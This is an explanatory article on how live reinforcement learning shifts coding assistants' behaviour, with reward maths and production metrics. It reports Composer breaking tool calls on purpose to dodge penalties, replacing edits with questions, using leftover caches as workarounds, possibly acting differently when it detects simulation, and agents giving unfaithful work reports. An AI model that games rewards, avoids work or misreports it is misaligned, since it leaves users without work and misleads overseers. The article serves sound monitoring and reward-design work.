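# Monitoring deployed reinforcement-learning models for behavioural drift, and designing rewards that prevent it

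## Models that keep learning from their users, and what drift means

Some AI products keep training on their users' reactions after release. In one of them, the coding agent in the editor Cursor, the model began to change users' code less and less while its training reward increased.

Such products use reinforcement learning. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), following Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, describes it as a loop in which an agent acts, its environment responds, and the agent learns from the reward. The agent's *policy* is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the situation is its entire input, the action is its response, and the policy is the trained model itself. A *reward function* scores what happens after an action, and the model is trained to increase that score. Designers can rarely measure what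 they want, such as useful code, so they reward a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in like a thumbs-up.

### How reward changes a policy

Cursor Tab is the feature that predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains its training with the policy gradient, a formula for the direction in which to move a model's weights so that average reward goes up:

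$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s, \theta) \cdot R(s, a)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action, $\theta$ the model's weights, $\pi$ the policy, $R$ the reward and $J$ the average reward. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi$ is the change in the weights that would make action $a$ more likely. Each observed action therefore changes the weights in proportion to the reward it earned, making that action more likely if the reward was positive and less likely if it was negative.

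These pulls compete because the probabilities in any situation must add up to one. For the same reason, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi$ averages to zero over the policy's own actions, so subtracting the situation's average reward from $R$ leaves the gradient unchanged. Training therefore makes an action more likely if its reward is above the average for its situation, and less likely if it is below. An action that earns zero still becomes more likely in situations where the alternatives earn negative rewards.

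In Jain's simplified reward for Tab, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the user would accept with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$. At $p = 0.10$ this is −0.15, which is worse than showing nothing, so training makes the suggestion less common. At $p = 0.60$ it is 0.35, so training makes the suggestion more common. The policy ends up showing suggestions when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25 percent. Cursor's real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and possible jumps to other places in the code. Showing nothing is one form of *abstention*, which covers any response that leaves the task undone for now, including a refusal or a question.

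### A training loop that runs on live users

Most language models do not learn this way once they are in use. According to *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), the dominant approach is still offline: developers train on human annotations or in simulated environments, then deploy a static model that gains nothing from its encounters with users. Cursor trains in simulation too. But a simulated environment contains no real user, and Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post of March 2026, point out that the person is much harder to simulate than the computer. Composer is Cursor's agent, a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code on request. Its live training goes as follows:

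1. Cursor serves the current *checkpoint*, a saved version of the model's weights, to users.
2. Software in the editor records how users respond. One cycle takes in billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.
3. Data pipelines turn those records into rewards.
4. The training system works out how to adjust all the weights and applies the change.
5. Cursor runs the new version through its evaluation suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
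6. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new checkpoint and the cycle begins again.

The whole process takes about five hours, so users can encounter several versions of Composer in a day. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and is updated faster. According to Jain, it takes one and a half to two hours to deploy a new version and gather enough user responses for the next update.

Step 3 requires a good deal of judgement because users do not give the model explicit rewards. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) notes that conversations come without labels or scores and offer only implicit signs, such as a follow-up message suggesting that an answer was wrong. Even Tab's yes-or-no signal needs a rule for what counts as a rejection. In an outside reproduction of the Tab loop, RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), the editor plugin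 reports a rejection when the user has not pressed Tab within ten seconds or has edited something else. That project had too few real users, so a language model graded the completions instead, which makes its gains weak evidence about learning from people. Cursor has disclosed less about Composer's reward. Jackson and colleagues state that part of it derives from the edits the model makes. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast recorded weeks after the launch of Composer 2, the model's research lead Federico Cassano spoke of finding signals that a user was "happy or sad" and would not describe the reward further.

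The hurry is necessary because the policy gradient averages over actions drawn from the policy being updated. After one update, the stored responses come from the previous policy, and the formula no longer strictly applies to them. Data from the version being updated is called *on-policy data*, and in a live product the only way to get more of it is to deploy the new version and observe how users respond. Stale data also records how users reacted while some behaviour was still rare, so training on it can keep strengthening that behaviour after the new version has made it common. This is a kind of *over-optimisation*, which means training past the point at which a higher proxy still means a better result. Jackson and colleagues give it as a reason to stay on-policy or nearly so.

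Staying on-policy uses processors inefficiently. Cassano said that they stand idle for long stretches of the live cycle, whereas simulated training can collect data and update the model at the same time if slightly old data is acceptable. *CLaaS* (2026), a research system, keeps live interactions in a replay buffer, a store of past experience, so that it can learn from fewer of them. Live data is also noisier than simulated data. In simulation, a model can attempt one task 16 or 128 times, and the training system can compare the attempts. A user's request yields only one attempt, which has to be compared with an average from other people's requests, some easier and some harder. Jackson and colleagues report that the live objective therefore needs large batches before progress shows.

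Their measured gains are modest. In an A/B test, which gives two versions to separate groups of users at the same time, a version of Composer 1.5 with live training produced edits that stayed in the codebase 2.28 percent more often and drew 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The post gives no margins of error. Live training needs a model that people already want to use, because a bad one would get no feedback. It therefore refines a policy already trained in simulation.

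Other products update their models in separate releases. GitHub released new versions of the model behind Copilot's next edit suggestions, a feature much like Tab, in April, May and November. Nearly thirty candidates over the summer failed to beat the May version. GitHub tests each candidate offline and has its own engineers use it, then runs an A/B experiment on the most promising ones. Behaviour can still shift from one release to the next, but in a few visible steps, and a version that stays in place for months provides a baseline for comparison.

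A live loop spreads the same shift over many small steps. At five hours a cycle, it produces 144 checkpoints in thirty days. Suppose each one lowered the agent's *edit rate*, the share of its responses in which it changes the user's code, by 0.3 percent of its current value. No checkpoint would look alarming next to the previous one, but the edit rate would fall by 35 percent over the month. To detect this, engineers need a *reference checkpoint*, an earlier version kept frozen for comparison.

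Cursor's later publications add little to the March account. On the podcast, Cassano gave the interval as "every few hours". His team was trying to shorten it for stability while they settled the training settings, and he expected to lengthen it again as the agent took on longer tasks. Robinson (2026), in *Recursive Model Improvement*, a talk on Cursor's training, describes a less direct route, in which user feedback and A/B tests inform the evaluations and practice tasks for the next round of training. Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). By July, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI had acquired Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That month SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, which the two firms had trained together, partly on recorded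 data from real developer-agent interactions, which Cursor says amounted to trillions of tokens. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6*, from August, does not mention a live loop, and Cursor does not say in any of these accounts whether Composer's five-hour cycle still runs.

The most recent production loop from another company is slower and has more checks before release. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent at Keeta, the food-delivery arm of the Chinese company Meituan. Each update draws on the agent's own failures, and a person approves every release. Over five rounds, the share of conversations marked as bad on inspection fell from 6.42 to 1.97 percent. The public evidence for fully live training on a cycle of hours therefore still comes mostly from one company's own claims.

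### What counts as behavioural drift

*Behavioural drift* is a lasting change, across checkpoints, in how often a policy does something in comparable situations. To make this exact, choose a behaviour $b$, such as editing code or asking a question, and a fixed collection of situations $D$. The rate of $b$ at checkpoint $k$ is

$$r_k(D) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\left[\pi_k(b \mid s)\right]$$

The policy has drifted in behaviour $b$ if $r_k(D)$ moves away from the reference checkpoint's rate $r_0(D)$ and stays away in later versions. This definition covers one named behaviour at a time, whereas KL divergence measures how far the whole distribution of actions has moved.

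A production dashboard does not display $r_k(D)$. It displays the rate on whatever users happened to ask that day, $r_k(D_k)$, and a change in that figure has two parts:

$$r_k(D_k) - r_0(D_0) = \left[r_k(D_0) - r_0(D_0)\right] + \left[r_k(D_k) - r_k(D_0)\right]$$

The left bracket measures drift, and the right bracket measures the effect of changed traffic. For example, an agent might edit code in 90 percent of bug reports and 20 percent of general questions. If bug reports fall from 80 to 60 percent of requests, its overall edit rate drops from 76 to 62 percent even though the policy has not changed.

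"Situation" has to include the product's instructions and tools as well as the user's words. Keeta's staff can revise the agent's business rules even while a version is serving, and the same weights then act differently because their input has changed. The definition counts this as a change of situation, not as drift. The distinction is somewhat less clear for agents, because an agent's earlier actions in a long task produce the situations it faces later. Comparing checkpoints from the opening request onwards partly solves this problem, but users may also learn to phrase their requests differently when a model's behaviour changes.

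*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. It can cause drift, but either can occur without the other. Jackson and colleagues describe a case where both occurred. Cursor at first discarded any training example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, that is, a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. This hack was also drift because the share of invalid calls grew. Such calls are also *degenerate behaviour*, since they avoid a penalty without doing the task. The fall in Composer's edit rate likewise began with a quirk in the reward. But if the reference checkpoint already performs a hack and the rate stays steady, there is no drift, and a comparison with that checkpoint will miss the hack. A model can also become too passive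 without any reward to hack. GitHub's first attempt at next edit suggestions often chose to do nothing, and it had learned from finished code changes, before the team turned to reinforcement learning.

Drift, as defined here, can be good or bad, and an intended improvement counts too. Cursor's Tab, for example, changed a great deal without anything being wrong. Jain reports that the new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the old one, with a 28 percent higher *accept rate*, the share of shown suggestions that users accept. If traffic was comparable, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with a fifth fewer interruptions. GitHub's May release followed the same pattern, after developers had complained of too many suggestions. At the data company Snowflake, by contrast, a new autocomplete model made 20 percent more suggestions, and acceptance rose from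 17.80 to 26.35 percent. A rise or fall in the action rate is therefore not enough by itself to tell whether a model has improved.

Under Jain's simplified reward, behaviour can also change while reward holds steady. In an invented example of 1,000 requests, the user would accept a suggestion with a probability of 60 percent in 400 requests, 25 percent in 300 and 5 percent in the other 300. An older checkpoint makes a suggestion when the probability is at least 25 percent, and a newer one only when it is 60 percent.

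| | Older checkpoint | Newer checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward per request | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Suggestions shown | 700 | 400 |
| Suggestions accepted | 315 | 240 |
| Accept rate | 45% | 60% |

When a completion has a 25 percent chance of being accepted, showing it and staying silent both earn zero on average, so the gradient does not hold the policy in place. Noise in the updates or a side effect of learning elsewhere can tip it either way. If it shifts towards silence, the average reward stays flat and the accept rate rises, while users receive 75 fewer completions that they would have accepted and 225 fewer that they would have rejected. These two changes cancel exactly in the reward. If the designers chose the wrong weights for acceptances and rejections, users are worse off and the average reward does not show it.

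## How a reward can teach a coding assistant to stop editing

In both the invalid tool calls and the falling edit rate that Jackson and colleagues describe, Composer avoided the penalty for a failed attempt by leaving the task undone. Both faults appeared while the product was still called Cursor. It was renamed Grok Build on 30 November 2026, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

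### Invalid tool calls as a way out

Cursor discarded the examples with invalid tool calls, as is normal for malformed records in most data work, but this left those failures out of the score. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" that it could avoid being scored this way and broke its calls deliberately. Policy-gradient training can produce the same behaviour without any such insight.

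Take a single task. Let $q$ be the probability that the policy makes an invalid call on it, $\mu$ the average reward of its valid attempts, and $b$ the baseline, the average reward that the training system subtracts from every score. In the simplest model, training adjusts one number, the log-odds of an invalid call, and a discarded example adds nothing to the update. The expected update is then proportional to

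$$q(1-q)(b-\mu)$$

If valid attempts at a task score below the baseline, training makes them less likely and invalid calls more likely. If they score above it, invalid calls become rarer. Discarding an invalid call therefore has the same effect as giving it exactly the average score, which is a good result on a hard task but a poor one on an easy task. This fits Cursor's observation that the invalid calls appeared on tasks the model was likely to fail.

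The baseline $b$ matters more on live traffic than in simulation. In simulation, the training system can use a task's own average reward as $b$, so $b-\mu$ is near zero and discarding does little harm. On live traffic, $b$ comes from other people's requests, so $\mu$ is below $b$ for every task harder than average.

The factor $q(1-q)$ is about 0.02 when 2 percent of responses contain an invalid call and 0.25 when half do, so the same gap in reward has roughly thirteen times the effect at the higher rate. Such a behaviour can therefore stay rare for many checkpoints and then spread quickly.

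Cursor fixed the fault by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. If an invalid call earns $-c$, the update becomes $q(1-q)(-c-\mu)$, which no longer depends on the baseline. Invalid calls now become rarer wherever a valid attempt earns more than $-c$ on average, so the size of the penalty matters. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failed attempt earns $-1$. If an invalid call also earns $-1$, a valid attempt is the better choice on any task with some chance of success. If an invalid call earns $-0.2$, the invalid call is still the better choice on tasks with less than a 40 percent chance of success. Jackson and colleagues do not give the penalty Cursor uses.

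A penalty can also be too small to change the model's behaviour. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* notes that one failed tool call among hundreds has a minimal effect on the final reward of a long task. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a correction that targets the faulty step. The training system inserts a short hint at that step, such as a list of the available tools, and computes the model's output probabilities with the hint present. It then trains the model to match those probabilities without the hint, at that step only.

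Discarding failures may also cause trouble outside tool calls. Some training systems mask attempts that run past the maximum length, so those attempts do not count in the update. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) cites a finding by Du and colleagues that masking made outputs grow too quickly. This growth would make sense if running over the limit had become a way to avoid a bad score, although longer answers may also have been more accurate. The report also cites Liu and colleagues, who found that masking made responses to short and medium-length tasks clearer and more accurate. Cursor saw no benefit from masking at small scale and kept the overlong attempts in training.

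### Questions in place of edits

Part of Composer's live reward comes from the edits it makes. According to Jackson and colleagues, the model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. Cursor wanted some of this behaviour, since a question is useful when a request is ambiguous and an overeager agent may change code when the user only wanted an answer. But because of a "particular quirk" in the reward, the incentive to hold back "never reverses", and without intervention edit rates "decrease precipitously". Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour.

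There is good reason to believe that a live reward produced this behaviour in a real product, since the company is reporting its own mistake. The cause within the reward has to be inferred, because the post does not explain the quirk or give the new formula. A chart plots Composer's edit percentage over time, but the text does not give a figure for the fall. It also omits which measurement revealed the problem, how many checkpoints reached users before the repair, and what users thought of the extra questions.

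Real coding requests often give an assistant reason to ask questions. Cursor builds CursorBench from its own engineers' sessions, and the *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives the benchmark's median task description as 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 for public benchmarks. The median solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of the public benchmark SWE-bench. A clarifying question usually looks reasonable when the description is that short, and a large change gives the user more to reject. Someone reading conversations one at a time might therefore not notice that a policy asks far too often.

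The episode bears on Jackson and colleagues' argument, in the same post, that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but harder to get away with. In simulation, they write, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas live users are trying to get things done and are less forgiving. If the reward truly captures what users want, raising it leads to a better model by definition.

Users' complaints can correct the model only through the reward, and this reward did not cover cases where the model abstained from editing. Cursor says it corrected the behaviour by monitoring the model and changing the reward function. Engineers can also inspect simulated training, where Cursor used monitoring tools to find two workarounds by Composer 2.5. The model recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover type-checking cache, and it reconstructed a third-party interface from compiled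 Java code.

### A reward with a turning point

The reward that Jain describes for Tab shows what it means for an incentive to reverse. Suppose that an accepted suggestion earns $a$, a rejected one costs $c$, and showing nothing earns zero. If the user would accept with probability $p$, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

$$pa - (1-p)c = (a+c)p - c$$

The expected reward is positive when $p$ exceeds $c/(a+c)$. With Jain's values of $a = 0.75$ and $c = 0.25$, the expected reward is $p - 0.25$, so the threshold is 25 percent. The threshold depends only on the ratio of $a$ to $c$, so a reward of 3 and a penalty of 1 would also give 25 percent. For a threshold of $t$, designers can set $a = 1-t$ and $c = t$.

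As the policy withholds its worst suggestions, the remaining ones are more likely to be accepted. Once it reaches this threshold, withholding another suggestion would lower the reward.

The threshold also depends on the score for silence. If silence scored 0.10, the threshold would rise to 35 percent. If silence and accepted suggestions both scored zero while rejected ones still scored −0.25, the threshold would be 100 percent, so training would favour silence unless acceptance was certain. A reward that penalised Composer's bad edits without crediting its good ones would have the same flaw, and this is one possible reading of "never reverses".

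Cursor trained the Tab model itself to decide when to suggest nothing, because it wanted to use what the model had already learned about the code. It could instead have kept the threshold in a separate filter. Jain recounts that Parth Thakkar found such a filter in GitHub Copilot in 2022. The filter computed a score from 11 features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing when the score was below 15 percent. Jain guesses that the score estimates the chance of acceptance. Engineers can read and change that kind of cut-off directly, but Tab's exists only as a tendency in the model's weights, so any update can move it.

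### How the incentive can fail to reverse

This example is illustrative and does not use Cursor's formula. An agent receives five equally common types of request, and its edits succeed with probability $p$ = 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively. It can ask questions instead of editing, starting with the type on which it does worst. One reward is the average success per edit. Another is the sum of $p - 0.25$ over the types that the agent still edits.

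| Types still edited | Edit rate | Average success per edit | Sum of $p - 0.25$ | Successful edits per five requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.6 | 1.40 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.7 | 1.35 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.8 | 1.10 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.9 |

If the reward is the average, dropping the type with the lowest chance of success raises it until all the remaining types have the same chance. If the reward is the sum, dropping a type with chance of success $p$ changes it by $-(p-0.25)$, whatever else the agent edits. Dropping the 0.1 type adds 0.15, but dropping the 0.3 type subtracts 0.05, so the agent loses reward by dropping any more types after the first. In the bottom row, the average is at its highest, but the agent completes 0.9 edits per five requests instead of 2.5.

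Training can optimise this average even if it isn't part of the reward. Suppose the system leaves question-only responses out of its data, as Cursor once left out invalid calls, and compares each edit with the average edit. The formula for discarded examples then applies, with $b$ as the average success per edit. At first $b$ is 0.5, so training replaces edits with questions on the 0.3 and 0.1 types. As those edits disappear, $b$ rises to 0.7, and the 0.5 type falls below it. Once the agent stops editing that type too, $b$ rises to 0.8, and training starts to replace edits on the 0.7 type.

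Keeping the questions in the data with a score of zero prevents this, because the baseline then cancels, as it did for the invalid calls. Each type then has its own comparison between editing and asking. Cursor's quirk may have been of this kind, but its account doesn't confirm this.

A charge for effort can have a similar effect on large tasks. In Composer 2's simulated training, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the reward includes a penalty that grows with the length of the work:

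$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-m}-1}{k(1-m)}$$

Here $x$ is a weighted total of tokens, tool calls and turns, while $k$ and $m$ set the shape of the curve. The penalty rises steeply at first and then more gently, so an extra step adds more to the penalty on a short task than on a long one. Cursor says the penalty taught the model to work efficiently, for example by making several tool calls in parallel.

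A question usually takes less effort than an edit. With the invented values $k=1$ and $m=0.5$, a question with an effort of 3 has a penalty of 2, and a long edit with an effort of 99 has a penalty of 18. Suppose that, before any effort penalty, an edit earns $p - 0.25$ and a question earns zero. If the reward then subtracts 0.02 times the penalty, the edit loses 0.32 more than the question, and the threshold for editing rises from 25 to 57 percent. At 0.05 times the penalty, the difference is 0.80 and the threshold passes 100 percent, so training would favour a question on every task of that size. Cursor does not say whether Composer's live reward included an effort penalty.

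Some training methods can magnify a tiny difference in reward. They take several attempts at one task, subtract the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divide the result by the group's standard deviation. If four attempts all solve the task and earn 1, but a style rule takes 0.01 off one of them, that attempt gets a score of −1.73. In a group with two successes worth 1 and two failures worth 0, each failure gets only −1. Cursor left out the division because it gave small behavioural differences far too much weight when every attempt was equally correct.

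Composer 2's simulated training produced other unplanned behaviours. The model began to leave long chains of thought in code comments, and at one stage it used only the terminal. Cursor watches for such changes and sometimes adds rewards to counter them. It also penalises poor tool use, such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished, though the model could avoid that penalty by never creating a list.

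### When fewer actions are an improvement

Tab's results suggest that falling activity is not always a fault. In Jain's figures, the new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions but had a 28 percent higher accept rate, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, assuming comparable traffic. Better filtering alone cannot explain this. Removing 21 percent of the old model's suggestions without losing any accepted ones would have raised the accept rate by only 26.6 percent (1 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 1.266). The new model must also have made some better suggestions, unless users' requests or habits had changed. However, the difference between 26.6 and 28 percent is small, and Jain gives no error bars.

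Under the simplified reward, the change is an improvement whatever the old accept rate was. Call that rate $\alpha$. For each suggestion that the old model made, the reward goes from $\alpha - 0.25$ to

$$0.79(1.28\alpha - 0.25) \approx 1.01\alpha - 0.20$$

The gain is at least 0.05, and nearly all of it comes from showing fewer suggestions that users reject. If the old accept rate was 30 percent, for example, rejections fell from 70 to about 49 for every 100 suggestions the old model made.

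This arithmetic treats all accepted suggestions as equally valuable, which can be misleading. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that the company optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. In the five-type example, adding a trivial sixth type with a 0.95 chance of success would raise the average from 0.5 to 0.575 without improving any of the agent's other work. GitHub began to optimise also for the number of accepted characters that stay in the user's code, and it reports a 20 percent gain on that measure. Jain does not report how long Tab's accepted suggestions were or how much of their text users kept, so the figures don't rule out a shift towards easier suggestions.

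Even so, Tab's decline differs from Composer's. Tab offers suggestions that nobody has requested, and a programmer who sees none can carry on typing. Someone using Composer has asked for something, so an unnecessary question delays the work and requires a reply. Under Jain's reward for Tab, more silence eventually lowers the score, whereas Composer's incentive had no such limit. The number of accepted Tab suggestions also held steady as the total fell. Jackson and colleagues give no comparable figure for Composer, such as the number of lasting edits per request, which would help to distinguish useful restraint from avoidance. In the five-type example, the agent loses 4 percent of its successful edits when it gives up the worst type and 64 percent when it gives up four types.

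Composer's A/B results cannot rule out the editing fault, though nothing suggests that the tested version had it. The live-trained version's edits persisted slightly more often, but if that rate is a share of the edits made, it would also rise if the agent skipped risky ones. Latency fell by 10.3 percent in the same test, which could mean the agent worked faster or did less work.

Evaluations before release can miss the difference too, particularly if they test only one side of it. For Composer 2, Cursor uses an "eager editing" evaluation, made up of questions the model should answer without changing any code. A model that never edited would make none of the mistakes it tests for. Cursor also tests how the model handles ambiguous prompts, and a model that never edited would fail most CursorBench tasks, but a moderate shift towards asking questions would be harder to catch. On Sequoia Capital's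 podcast, Cassano said that a model can sometimes recognise a simulated environment and behave differently there than in production.

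## What to measure in production

An evaluation suite can miss a moderate shift from editing to asking questions, so engineers also have to look for it in live use. Production measurements fall into five types. Each misses something, and a policy can score well on each without helping the user.

| Family | Failure it reveals | What it misses | Empty way to score well |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action rates**: edits, questions, refusals, suggestions shown, invalid tool calls | Avoiding work, or acting too often | Whether the action was right | Make trivial edits |
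| **Delayed outcomes**: edits that persist, characters retained, reverted work | Work that users accept and later remove | Work never attempted, and code nobody checked | Attempt only small, safe edits |
| **User reactions**: dissatisfied follow-ups, ratings, abandoned sessions | Faults that users notice and object to | Faults that users repair silently or never notice | Claim success confidently |
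| **Effort and form**: length, comments, latency, number of steps | Padding, loops, giving up early | Whether the task got done | Stop early, or pad to the usual length |
| **Misconduct rates**: faults that a classifier finds, such as false claims of success | A known fault in conversations that look normal | Faults nobody has defined | Do little and claim little |

### Counting what the agent does

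Action rates measure drift most directly and are available as soon as the model responds, but they are only useful when split by type of request. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analyses almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. In 18.2 percent of prompts, the developer mainly wanted to understand existing code, and an agent that changed nothing in response to those prompts would be behaving correctly.

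An agent's question rate can reveal avoidance sooner than its edit rate. In SWE-chat, Anthropic's agent Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 percent of turns. Suppose an agent asks questions at that rate and edits code in 60 percent of turns, and then a further 3 percent of turns switch from edits to questions. The edit rate falls from 60 to 57 percent, while the question rate doubles from 3 to 6 percent. If turns are independent, engineers need nearly six times as many turns to detect the change in the edit rate as in the question rate, because a rate near 60 percent varies more by chance than one near 3 percent.

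Cursor monitors failed tool calls in a similar way, as Heule and Katz describe in *Continually improving our agent harness*. The harness, which is the software that connects Cursor's agent to its tools, sorts errors by cause, such as invalid arguments or an outage at a supplier, and computes a normal error rate for each tool and each model. An alert goes off when errors rise well above that rate. This could catch a habit like Composer's invalid calls, provided the normal rate comes from a fixed reference checkpoint. If engineers recompute the rate for every new version, it rises along with the fault, and the alert may not go off.

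Heule and Katz also saw one model start refusing work as its context window, the text it can take in at once, filled up. Splitting the refusal rate by conversation length would show this pattern, which an overall rate could hide.

Measures of effort, such as latency, token use and the number of tool calls, are just as quick to collect but harder to interpret. Composer 1.5's lower latency is one example. Cursor tracks all three measures, but Heule and Katz consider them useful only as rough indicators.

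### Ratios and volumes

To tell whether a higher accept rate comes from better suggestions or merely from fewer, engineers need a denominator that the policy does not control. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), an early study of GitHub Copilot, counts *opportunities*, the moments when a rule in the editor and its plugin finds that a completion might be appropriate. Useful output per opportunity is then a product of three ratios:

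$$\frac{\text{retained characters}}{\text{opportunities}} = \frac{\text{shown}}{\text{opportunities}} \times \frac{\text{accepted}}{\text{shown}} \times \frac{\text{retained characters}}{\text{accepted}}$$

The accept rate is only the middle ratio. In this invented example it rises by a third while the amount of retained code falls by nearly half:

| Per 1,000 opportunities | Older checkpoint | Newer checkpoint |
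|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 500 | 300 |
| Suggestions accepted | 150 | 120 |
| Accept rate | 30% | 40% |
| Retained characters per accepted suggestion | 60 | 40 |
| Retained characters in total | 9,000 | 4,800 |

GitHub added accepted-and-retained characters to Copilot's targets because it was concerned about short suggestions, and it also tracks the completion-shown rate. In 2025, it reported a 12 percent higher acceptance rate alongside the 20 percent gain in retained characters. If both figures are per suggestion shown, each accepted suggestion left about 7 percent more text in the user's code (1.20 ÷ 1.12 ≈ 1.07). The total amount of retained text also depends on how many suggestions Copilot showed, which GitHub did not report in its post.

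For its next edit suggestions, GitHub does publish a shown rate for each release, compared in an A/B test with the version then in production. If the acceptance rate is per suggestion shown, multiplying the two changes gives the change in accepted suggestions:

| Release | Shown rate | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
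| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4.5% |

The November release had the largest rise in acceptance rate, but it was the only release in which users accepted fewer suggestions in total. It may still have been the better model, because the rate at which developers hid suggestions fell by 25.6 percent. If that rate is also measured per suggestion shown, the number of hidden suggestions fell by about 44 percent. Many developers would accept that trade, but a team can't see it from the acceptance rate alone.

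A volume can also fall before a team has enough data to be sure of it. De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026), in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, tested small classifiers in JetBrains code editors. One kind, a filter, hides completions that the user seems unlikely to want. In tests with 157 to 278 users, filters raised the accept rate by 33 to 48 percent, while the share of all written code that came from completions fell by 10 to 14 percent. Only the rise was statistically significant. Another classifier decides when to request a completion. In a test with about 3,500 users, it raised the accept rate by 2.7 percent and lowered the share of code from completions by 2.4 percent, and both changes were significant.

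Old logs don't reliably predict how volumes will change. The JetBrains team set its request classifier to block about 20 percent of completions, but the number generated per user fell by only 13.8 percent because users had changed how they worked with the tool, which created more opportunities for completions.

### Whether kept code is useful code

Retention measures whether users keep the suggestions they accept, which the acceptance rate doesn't show. Ansible Lightspeed, a completion service for writing automation scripts, had an acceptance rate of 65.92 percent. When *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) excluded suggestions that users later deleted or heavily changed, the rate fell to 49.08 percent, so about a quarter of the accepted suggestions were of little use as written.

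Cursor has a similar measure for its agent, called the Keep Rate. According to Heule and Katz, it is the fraction of the agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. A low Keep Rate suggests that users had to correct the code or ask the agent to try again.

A high rate is harder to interpret, because people also keep code that they have not checked. In SWE-chat, 59.4 percent of all agent-written code survived into the users' commits. Survival was 65.0 percent in sessions where the agent wrote virtually all of the committed code, and 55.9 percent where the human and the agent shared the writing. Yet an automatic security scan found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in the agent-written sessions and 0.15 in the shared ones. Baumann and colleagues caution that the higher survival may reflect either better output or less scrutiny. The two groups may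 also have been working on different kinds of project, so the comparison does not prove that careless review caused the difference.

A later change to the code doesn't prove that it was bad either. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed code from 215 open-source repositories and treated modification as neutral, since developers also change code to add features. Their invented example shows how much the counting method matters. One contribution adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and 99 others add 10 lines each, which nobody touches. As a result, 91 percent of the lines have changed but only 1 percent of the contributions have.

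Such choices can decide a study's result. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), the same researchers reanalysed code from Devin, an agent sold as an autonomous engineer. When each line counted as independent evidence, 15 of 22 versions of the analysis across repositories found that developers modified Devin's code sooner than human code. When the analysis allowed for lines in one repository changing together, only 3 of the 22 found this.

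Comparing two checkpoints is easier for a company because it can apply the same definition of retention to both. It should fix the time window and the unit in advance, and weight each task equally so that one enormous edit does not dominate. The comparison will still be biased if the new checkpoint attempts different work, because a policy that avoids difficult edits will have a higher retention rate under almost any definition.

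### What users' reactions leave out

Users rarely give explicit ratings. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) asked users of the open-source coding agent OpenHands for a star rating each time the agent finished a piece of work. Only about 5 percent of interactions received one, and rated sessions contained more messages from the user than unrated ones. To make use of the unrated interactions, the researchers trained a model to predict satisfaction, then corrected its predictions using the real ratings. This narrowed the margins of error by nearly 40 percent compared with an ordinary A/B test. But the correction assumes that rated and unrated sessions are alike, and the difference in message counts gives some reason to doubt that.

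Follow-up messages are far more common, and Cursor uses a language model to check them for signs of satisfaction. Heule and Katz treat a user moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success, and a user pasting in an error trace as a reliable sign of failure.

There is some evidence that user dissatisfaction follows real faults. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-chat cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim about its work and the agent admitted the error. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28 percent of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90 percent in other sessions. The comparison is partly circular because every case begins with a challenge from the user, but the figure was still 30.71 percent when those opening challenges were excluded.

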